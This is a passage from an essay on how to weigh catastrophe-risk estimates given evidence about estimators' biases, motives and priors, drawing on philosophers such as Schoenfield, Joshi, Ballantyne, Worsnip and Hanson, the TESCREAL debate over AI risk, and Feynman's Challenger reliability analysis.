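| Kelly's total-evidence view | Between 2.1% and 10% | 2.1% |

All three positions imply the same answer for Tom, for different reasons. Their answers for Ruth would also be nearly the same if the former students had done very well on the test, because then even a calibrationist would let her stay close to 10%.

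Ruth can't tell which column she is in, because Tom's papers seem just as convincing to him as hers do to her. If someone advises both of them to hold whatever their papers really support, both will stay at 10%. Kelly's view has a milder form of the same problem. To know how far to come down, Ruth has to judge how good her papers are, and Tom would probably judge his to be equally good.

Schoenfield suggests distinguishing the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. Someone who needs to leave at 10:30 but always runs late does better by planning to leave at 10:00. If everyone who took the course could reliably do what their evidence required, "believe what the papers support" would be an excellent plan. Given how the former students performed, "go back to 2.1%" is a better plan to make. Ruth loses something by adopting it, because her reading happened to be right, but neither she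 nor Tom could have known that from their own reading.

### Can the doubt fit into a Bayesian calculation?

The 2.1% figure came from applying the formula for the director's report to Ruth's own conclusion, which may not be legitimate. A Bayesian reasoner works out in advance how probable a claim would be given each thing she might learn, and adopts that probability when she learns it. Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, argues that doubts about one's own reasoning don't easily fit this pattern.

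Her example is a cargo pilot who wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. Before take-off, the pilot might accept that certain gauge readings would make this very probable. The same readings would make it just as probable if she were short of oxygen when she saw them, because the state of her brain doesn't affect the fuel. By her own advance assessment, she should stay confident even if she later learns that she is short of oxygen. If her confidence drops to 50%, she breaks the Bayesian rule, and before take-off she would have expected this to make her less accurate.

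Doubts about a witness or an instrument don't cause this problem. The juror could have worked out before the trial that a report of a blue car would be no evidence of the car's color if the street lamps made every car look blue. When he learns about the lamps and goes back to his prior, he is following the Bayesian rule.

An obvious solution is to treat the pilot's reasoning as an instrument too. She starts undecided about what the gauge readings support, does the calculation, gets the result that they support having enough fuel, and becomes confident. When she hears about the hypoxia, she goes back to being undecided.

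Schoenfield shows that this doesn't work. If it is rational to be undecided about what the gauge readings support until she has done the calculation, it is also rational to be undecided about the fuel, given those readings alone. So the readings alone don't support confidence that she has enough fuel. The pilot's calculation led her to conclude that they do, but if she understood this argument, she would know that her conclusion was false. The problem arises because "rational" describes both what the instrument is meant to measure and how the pilot should use it.

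Schoenfield therefore suggests a different account of what the pilot is unsure about. She distinguishes the answer someone would give within a few seconds from the answer they would reach after careful thought. At first the pilot doesn't know what her careful answer will be, but she trusts it as she would trust an expert. She becomes confident when she finds out what it is, then stops trusting it when she learns that she was short of oxygen when she reached it. Throughout, the pilot is uncertain about what she would conclude and how far to rely on it, not about what rationality requires. Schoenfield calls this a sketch and offers it to explain what she herself does when she gives up a belief for such reasons, not as a theory of how a perfectly rational person would think.

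Ruth's calculation makes sense on this account. Before the course she didn't know what she would conclude, so her conclusion was evidence, though the former students' results show that it was weak evidence. The 2.1% is the risk given that someone with her training thinks the hazard is serious. It doesn't measure what the papers support, so Lasonen-Aarnio could accept the arithmetic and still hold that they support 10%.

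### Beliefs that show whose side someone is on

Few readers will have test results for people who share their background. Joshi, in *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, offers something they can check instead. Pilots can't feel hypoxia, but they can read their altitude and follow rules that they settled on before they took off. Similarly, Joshi thinks people should lower their confidence in a belief when three conditions hold:

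1. The individual pays almost nothing for being wrong.
2. People who matter to the individual pay close attention to whether they hold the belief, and reward or punish them for it.
3. The evidence is so complex that nobody can easily check who is right.

Joshi's example is Susan, who thinks human-caused climate change is bunk. A bad climate policy may do society great harm, but Susan's opinion has almost no effect on which policy is chosen. If her friends and neighbours agree with her, however, she could lose a lot by changing her mind. Joshi argues that in these conditions a belief can become a sign of loyalty rather than a guide to the world. Susan could pretend to agree with her community, but people are fairly good at detecting lies, and constantly saying one thing while thinking another is a strain, so it is easier for her to believe what they believe.

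Ruth wouldn't notice this happening. She would remember the evidence on one side more readily, and find fault more quickly with arguments on the other. Joshi cites research in which people who were good with numbers still made mistakes when the data conflicted with their politics, and he reports that political knowledge usually makes such effects worse. So they may still affect Ruth even after a year of careful study.

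Joshi writes about politics, religion and ideology, but we can ask whether views about catastrophe meet his conditions. Most people would lose very little by being wrong about the probability of extinction. Ruth's opinion won't affect whether a disease kills everyone, and she may never find out whether her estimate was good. But if she were about to give up a medical career to work on the hazard, she could lose years to a mistake. Once she had given it up, though, she might find it harder to admit that she had been wrong.

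The evidence about AI and engineered diseases is complex enough to meet the third condition, but the rate of large asteroid impacts on Earth is easier to check.

The second condition varies most from person to person. Hardly anyone loses friends over an estimate of the risk from asteroids. Joshi makes a similar point about the claim that aliens built the pyramids, which people tend to find puzzling or funny rather than infuriating. But someone whose employer and closest friends are all trying to prevent an AI catastrophe might have a lot to lose by putting the risk at 0.1%. Joshi advises people to work out which groups matter to their success. A professor in California, for example, probably cares what colleagues think but not what a plumber in Minnesota thinks.

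Even a close community may insist only that the danger is serious and leave its members free to say 5% or 50%. If a group enforced a particular number, we would expect its members' estimates to be similar. AI researchers' estimates vary so widely that the profession as a whole probably doesn't enforce one, though smaller circles within it might.

So two people can hold the same estimate for the same hazard while only one has reason to worry about Joshi's conditions. Joshi doesn't say how far that person should lower their confidence. He thinks beliefs people form to gain social rewards were never justified, which makes them worse than Aisha's, since she reasoned well. But meeting the three conditions shows only that social rewards may have influenced a belief.

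Ruth could ask herself what she would lose by telling her friends that the risk was 1%, and whether she reached 10% before or after she met them. If she reached it before, her friends can't be the reason. If she reached it afterwards and has a lot to lose, she has some reason to move back towards 2.1%, but none to go below it just to show her independence. As Joshi points out, someone who rejects whatever his group believes avoids this objection, but his beliefs may be just as badly founded.

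## Applying the same standard to low estimates and to oneself

People who give low estimates can have a stake in them too. A company that sells equipment for experiments on dangerous viruses earns more if the public thinks the experiments are safe, and a biologist who runs them would probably rather not believe that his work could kill everyone. If readers discount the pandemic director's 10% because of her donors but accept the biologist's reassurance without asking who pays him, they are using facts about authors to protect an opinion they already hold.

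### What someone must know before calling an opponent biased

The philosopher Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines how people get from "she disagrees with me" to "she is biased, so I can discount what she says". He defines bias as a tendency to form inaccurate or unreasonable beliefs. A biased person can still be right sometimes. Anyone who calls her biased needs evidence about how she forms her beliefs, and Ballantyne considers four ways to get that evidence.

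One way to conclude that an opponent is biased is to assume that you are right and infer that she must be biased because she disagrees. Ballantyne, like Vavova, rejects this reasoning because it would let anyone dismiss every opponent, including far more knowledgeable ones.

Another is to point to overwhelming evidence that she has seen and refused to accept. This works against members of the Flat Earth Society who know about the photographs taken from space. It seldom works for catastrophe estimates, because the evidence is hardly ever strong enough to require everyone to accept the same number.

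People can also argue that they are less biased than their opponents. The philosopher Richard Fumerton admitted that he risked sounding "like a bit of a jerk" when he wrote that he thought he had more self-knowledge than a great many other academics. He thought this allowed him to partly discount respected intellectuals' disagreement with him.

The most promising way is to identify something that usually distorts judgments of this kind. Imagine that you are at a school music contest and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion because parents seldom judge their own children impartially, and that reason doesn't depend on who played better. But if he is also a professional contest judge with training in how to avoid favouritism, you can no longer be so sure. To discount the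 director in this way, a reader would need good reason to accept four claims:

1. Money from frightened donors tends to distort estimates like hers.
2. She depends on such money.
3. Nothing offsets its influence, such as outside reviewers who must approve her figures.
4. The reader has looked properly for anything that might offset it.

The sponsorship studies support the first claim for drug trials and tobacco research, but nobody has tested it for catastrophe estimates. The fourth claim is easy to forget because people who suspect bias tend to look for more signs of it rather than for safeguards against it.

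Ballantyne mainly worries that people are poor judges of who is biased. Psychologists have found that we notice bias in others much more readily than in ourselves, a tendency they call the bias blind spot. We judge other people by what they do, but judge ourselves by introspection, which usually doesn't reveal our biases. We find only the memory of having tried to be fair. In some experiments, people who were given detailed reports of what others had been thinking believed the reports but still thought the others were more biased than themselves.

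We also tend to assume that any objective person would agree with us. In one study, students who opposed the American president's decision to invade Iraq saw self-interest as a bigger influence on him than supporters of the decision did. And we think well of ourselves. In a survey of college teachers, 94% rated their own work as above average.

An accusation of bias can therefore apply to the accuser too. A critic might say that the director's friends all expect a catastrophe, when the critic's own friends all find the idea ridiculous. If living among like-minded people distorts estimates, it may have distorted the critic's as well. Ballantyne concludes that we can't discount our opponents as often as we would like, and that we should be less confident of our disputed beliefs as a result.

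This is a good objection to Fumerton's approach, because the research directly undermines the claim "I am less biased than they are". The objection is weaker when someone has measured the influence. A reader who discounts a tobacco company's scientist can rely on studies about such scientists without having to trust his own sense of fairness. Ballantyne accepts that some cases are easy, such as those of Aksel's father and climate researchers funded by the oil industry.

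### Beliefs that suit the person who holds them

Readers who can't detect their own bias by looking inward can still ask whether a belief serves their interests. The philosopher Worsnip, in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, gives examples from across politics. A billionaire is convinced that income tax is theft. A conservative judge says she sets her politics aside and follows the plain meaning of the law, yet her readings reliably support conservative rulings. A socialist politician with close ties to trade unions thinks that protecting American jobs from foreign competition also helps the world's poor. Each is sincere and has sophisticated arguments, but their beliefs fit their interests so neatly that we should suspect the interests helped to produce them. Worsnip thinks that people who notice this about one of their own beliefs should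 usually become less confident in it, though convenience doesn't prove bias.

He distinguishes two ways a belief can be convenient. Someone may want it to be true, or may find it comfortable to believe whether or not it is true. The director presumably doesn't want a disease to kill everyone, but she may find it comfortable to believe that one could, because it makes her work matter. The biologist both wants his experiments to be safe and finds it comfortable to think that they are. So wishful thinking should push nearly everyone towards low estimates, while comfort can push either way. We can't infer from either how far anyone's estimate has actually moved.

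People can also start from different priors without any obvious motive. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, the economist Hanson (2006) argues that to keep a prior that differs from other people's, you must think the origin of your own was special. You must believe that yours would have been different only if the real chances had been different, while other people's priors vary for reasons unrelated to those chances. Two people who agree about how they both got their priors can't each believe this about themselves. Hanson shows that if they agree enough about those origins and reason consistently, they must have the same prior.

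Suppose a medical school tosses a coin to assign two students to teachers. One student gets an anxious teacher and leaves with a prior of 10% that an engineered disease will kill everyone. The other gets a relaxed teacher and leaves with 1%. The coin would have landed the same way however dangerous such diseases were, so neither student can say that the toss gave them the more accurate prior. They could still disagree if one of them thought the anxious teacher had learned from real outbreaks, but that would be a disagreement about the teacher, which they could look into. Hanson argues that you have no basis for thinking your beliefs are more accurate unless you have some basis for thinking your prior came from a process substantially better at tracking the truth.

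Hanson's result doesn't settle whether the students should believe 1%, 10% or something in between. His standard of consistency is also demanding, because it requires us to think that our priors would have differed only if the real chances had. Most of us think that a medieval upbringing would have given us foolish beliefs about disease, even though diseases would have behaved the same way. That seems sensible, but it breaks Hanson's rule. Still, we have good evidence that modern medicine is better than medieval medicine, whereas people who disagree about extinction have no comparable evidence that their own training was better.

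Many of them may simply assume that it was. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Hanson suggests that typical disagreements result from random influences combined with each person's prior belief that he reasons better than others. Ballantyne reports something very similar from psychology.

### How people respond when someone explains a belief

In *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo tested how ordinary people treat facts about where a belief comes from. The researchers, from Berkeley, Harvard and Princeton, ran five experiments with American adults recruited online.

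In the first, 173 people read about Michael, who learns from a brain scan that a certain region is active when he states one of his beliefs, such as that God exists. Participants who read that activity there usually accompanies true beliefs thought he should become more confident, and those who read that it usually accompanies false ones thought he should become less confident. Both responses are reasonable. But a third group, who read only that the region was associated with beliefs on that subject, also thought he should become more confident.

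The later experiments suggest why. In the fourth, 196 people read that belief in God went with a pattern of brain activity. The researchers varied whether the pattern was common or rare, and whether it showed that part of the brain was working as it evolved to or was defective. On a scale from −3 to 3, people thought Michael's confidence should rise by an average of 0.39 if his brain was working properly and fall by 0.45 if it was defective. How common the pattern was made no difference. Nobody had told them that this part of the brain evolved to produce true beliefs, so they were treating a healthy brain as a sign of accurate beliefs.

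This may help explain why people on both sides of the catastrophe debate call their opponents paranoid or in denial. Such words suggest that something is wrong with the person's mind, and readers may doubt the estimate for that reason, without asking whether people who are paranoid or in denial make less accurate estimates.

The fifth experiment compared people's reactions to explanations of their own beliefs and of beliefs they rejected. Each of its 539 participants read that scientists had linked either atheism or belief in God to either normal or abnormal brain activity. They then rated seven statements, including whether they would accept the finding and whether another team should repeat it first. Atheists were more sceptical of research linking atheism to abnormal brain activity than to normal activity, but when the research was about belief in God, they were more sceptical of the normal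 explanation. Believers leaned the same way, but their differences were small enough to be due to chance.

So the evidence for a double standard is clear only for the atheists, and even they may have been reasonable. Someone with good grounds for a belief should be surprised to hear that it comes from small seizures, and may fairly want the study repeated. The experiment can't distinguish this caution from a wish to protect the belief. It was also about religion, and nobody has run a similar test on people who disagree about the risk of extinction.

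### Motives and arguments in the dispute over AI

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the ideas behind the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do a very wide range of tasks. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven related movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, asks on its web page about the paper (*The TESCREAL Bundle*) how AGI became a dominant goal in the field and what motivates people to build it. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary of the paper also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, writes that the movements have a common ancestry, overlapping members, and beliefs about both utopia and apocalypse.

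The paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished, argues that engineers can test a system built for a particular purpose but can't properly test one whose uses nobody has defined. It also gives a genealogy, in which much of the motivation for building AGI has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century and many of the eugenicists' prejudices remain.

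Readers can assess the argument about testing without knowing anything about eugenics. If the argument is right, it is a reason to expect more danger from AGI. The genealogy has no bearing on whether AGI would kill everyone, though it could matter to a reader who wants to know which outcomes estimators count as catastrophes or whose losses they tend to overlook. To show that people who work on AGI today are prejudiced, Gebru and Torres need evidence about those people, not about who influenced them.

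Some replies also mix arguments with attacks on people. Pirate Wires' *Robots are Racist*, a hostile opinion piece, presents Gebru's reasoning as the crude inference that utopian thinking began with eugenics, everyone working on AGI is a utopian, and so they are all eugenicists. That would be a genetic fallacy, but Gebru's claim that certain prejudices have survived is more modest. The piece accepts that her doubts about building something so unpredictable are reasonable, if debatable, but adds that this is one of her few reasonable positions.

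A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum responded better, in a discussion of *Conspiracy theories, left futurism, and the attack on TESCREAL*. The commenter belonged to the movement under attack and thought that Gebru and Torres sometimes said false or misleading things about it. But the commenter also thought that the movement's moral theories had a real problem, because they seemed to justify imposing unacceptable risks on people. The commenter considered working on this problem more worthwhile than getting upset about unfair critics.

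Gebru has also described talk of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess this kind of claim and deliberately set aside who makes it. Critics say, for example, that warnings of extinction attract investment. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the warnings caused this. They think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the concern. They also point out that many signers of the public warning of extinction were academics and others who didn't share the executives' financial interests.

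One of these researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. A reader who would point out that an author worked for Meta should point this out too, and then check the reasoning.

Critics of the warnings also have very different interests. Swoboda and colleagues mention Gebru, who distrusts AI companies, and Nick Clegg, who was a senior executive at Meta when he expressed his doubts. A reader who attributes Clegg's scepticism to his salary needs a different explanation for Gebru's.

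Yampolskiy, who puts the risk from AI at 99.9%, examines the causes of such scepticism in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which discusses the sceptics and their arguments in separate sections. He says that some sceptics have no training in the subject, some are experts in building AI but not in AI safety, and others haven't read the literature. He adds that many have careers, funding and shares that depend on unrestricted AI development. He compares them with the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and with the oil companies that dismissed concerns about the climate.

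When Yampolskiy turns to the arguments, he often answers them directly. Some sceptics say that superhuman AI is too far away to worry about, and he replies that working out how to make it safe might take even longer. That is a good reply whoever the sceptics work for. He also includes an objection that Alan Turing described in his paper on thinking machines, that their consequences would be so dreadful that we should hope and believe they are impossible. This is a clear case of wishful thinking, and Turing thought it hardly needed an answer.

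But Yampolskiy's account of sceptics' motives and failings would cover almost all of them. He discounts outsiders for having no training, and AI researchers for having the wrong training or a financial interest. That leaves mainly AI safety researchers, most of whom share his concern. He also writes that it is difficult for a sharp mind to study the best literature and remain unconvinced, which comes close to treating disagreement as a sign that something is wrong with the sceptic. And he gives weight to the number of people who hold a view only when they agree with him. He cites open letters signed by thousands of people as evidence of a consensus that AI risk is important, but responds to the majority of AI researchers who were not worried by saying that facts are not subject to a vote.

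To his credit, Yampolskiy acknowledges that he would benefit if the field of AI safety flourished. He suggests that scientists from other fields could act as impartial juries evaluating the evidence for particular claims. Ballantyne similarly suggests that people with a stake in a question should sometimes step aside, as journal editors do when they have a conflict of interest.

Yampolskiy and his opponents agree more than their accounts of each other's motives suggest. He thinks it is extremely hard to show that a general AI system will behave safely in new situations, and compares this to proving that a particular pit bull is safe around everyone. Gebru and Torres make nearly the same point about testing.

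### The managers and engineers of the space shuttle

Nobody can yet check these estimates against what happens, but we can check a very low estimate that an interested group gave for the space shuttle. After *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman joined the official investigation and wrote an appendix on the shuttle's reliability for its report. He found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

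By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 1 in a million. If the engineers had been right, it would have been about 39%.

A reader in 1985 couldn't have known this, and the shuttle's record would have been little help. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle program's 25th flight. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely, and if it was 1 in 100,000, they were almost certain to, so their safe return was slight evidence for the managers' estimate.

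The reader could have known that the managers had a launch schedule to keep and needed continued support from Congress. That was a reason to give their reassurance less weight, but it didn't show that the risk was 1 in 100. The engineers' jobs also depended on the shuttle, so the reader couldn't have decided which group to believe by asking who worked for the programme.

The record of other rockets was much better evidence. Feynman cites a count of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 failed, or about 1 in 24. He thought great care might reduce the failure rate to 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle relied on two such rockets. To justify a figure of 1 in 100,000, the managers would have needed very strong reasons to think theirs were thousands of times safer than earlier ones. Readers had grounds to ask for those reasons because of the managers'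 motives, and could judge from the earlier failures how strong the reasons needed to be.

We should be careful about generalising from this case. Like Johnson's examples of flawed institutions, it is well known because it ended in disaster. Like Yampolskiy's examples of tobacco and oil companies, it shows that people with a stake in the matter can give estimates that are far too low, but not how often they do. People assessing human extinction also have no record comparable to the 2,900 earlier flights.

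### What a sacrifice shows

Some people act against their own financial interests. In September 2026, NDTV reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had left the AI company Anthropic before he had earned the right to keep his equity. He warned that AI could kill all humans. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Swoboda and colleagues mention, left Google in 2023, mainly so that he could criticise the company freely.

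If Coxon gave up a large sum to leave, he probably believes what he says, because someone who only wanted money would have waited. But sincere people are often wrong, and some have sold their homes because they expected the world to end on a particular day.

A resignation is also weak evidence about the size of the risk. A researcher might well leave whether he thought the chance that his employer's products would kill everyone was 5% or 90%. A reader needs his reasons to choose between those figures. If he saw unpublished results at the company, they could be important evidence, but they would be just as important if he had given up nothing by leaving. The conclusions of colleagues who saw the same results would also help, although those who stayed had a financial reason to play down the danger.

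Resigning can also bring less obvious rewards, such as public attention and the admiration of friends, and a rich person may hardly miss the money. We should apply the same reasoning to people who come to believe the risk is low. If an AI safety researcher loses her job and most of her friends for saying the risk is tiny, she has given equally good evidence of sincerity. A reader who calls Coxon brave and the researcher a sell-out, or the reverse, is judging them by their conclusions.

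### Swapping the conclusion

Readers can test themselves for this. Suppose a reader puts the risk from an engineered disease at 1%, and the director puts it at 10%. He can imagine that she had said 0.1%, a tenth of his own figure instead of ten times it, while everything else he knows about her stays the same. Then he can ask how each fact about her should affect how far he believes her estimate.

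| What he knows about her | She says 10% | She says 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Her past forecasts were often far out, in both directions | Give it less weight | Give it equally little weight |
| The odds she gives are usually three times too high | Correct it to about 3.6% | Correct it to about 0.03% |
| She depends on frightened donors | Give it less weight | Give it more weight |
| She gave up a better-paid job to publish it | She is probably sincere | She is probably sincere |

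Swapping her high estimate for a low one can change how much he should discount it, because only the high estimate serves her interest in donations. But if he complains that she has never treated a patient when she says 10%, and would quote her if she said 0.1%, his real objection is to the number. He should hold her lack of clinical experience against both estimates or against neither.

He can then do the same for himself. Perhaps most of his friends find talk of extinction embarrassing, and he has read three books by sceptics and none by anyone who is worried. If someone whose friends and reading all leaned towards alarm had arrived at 10%, he would probably want to know what they had missed, so he should also ask what he has missed in arriving at 1%.

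A reader will find it hard to apply the same standard honestly once he knows the estimate. Ballantyne reports that when people try to correct a bias by arguing against their own view, they sometimes end up more convinced of that view. A better method would be to ask a friend to describe the estimator's record, funding and background without revealing the estimate. The reader can then write down how much weight he would give a high figure from this person, and how much he would give a low one, before learning which it was.
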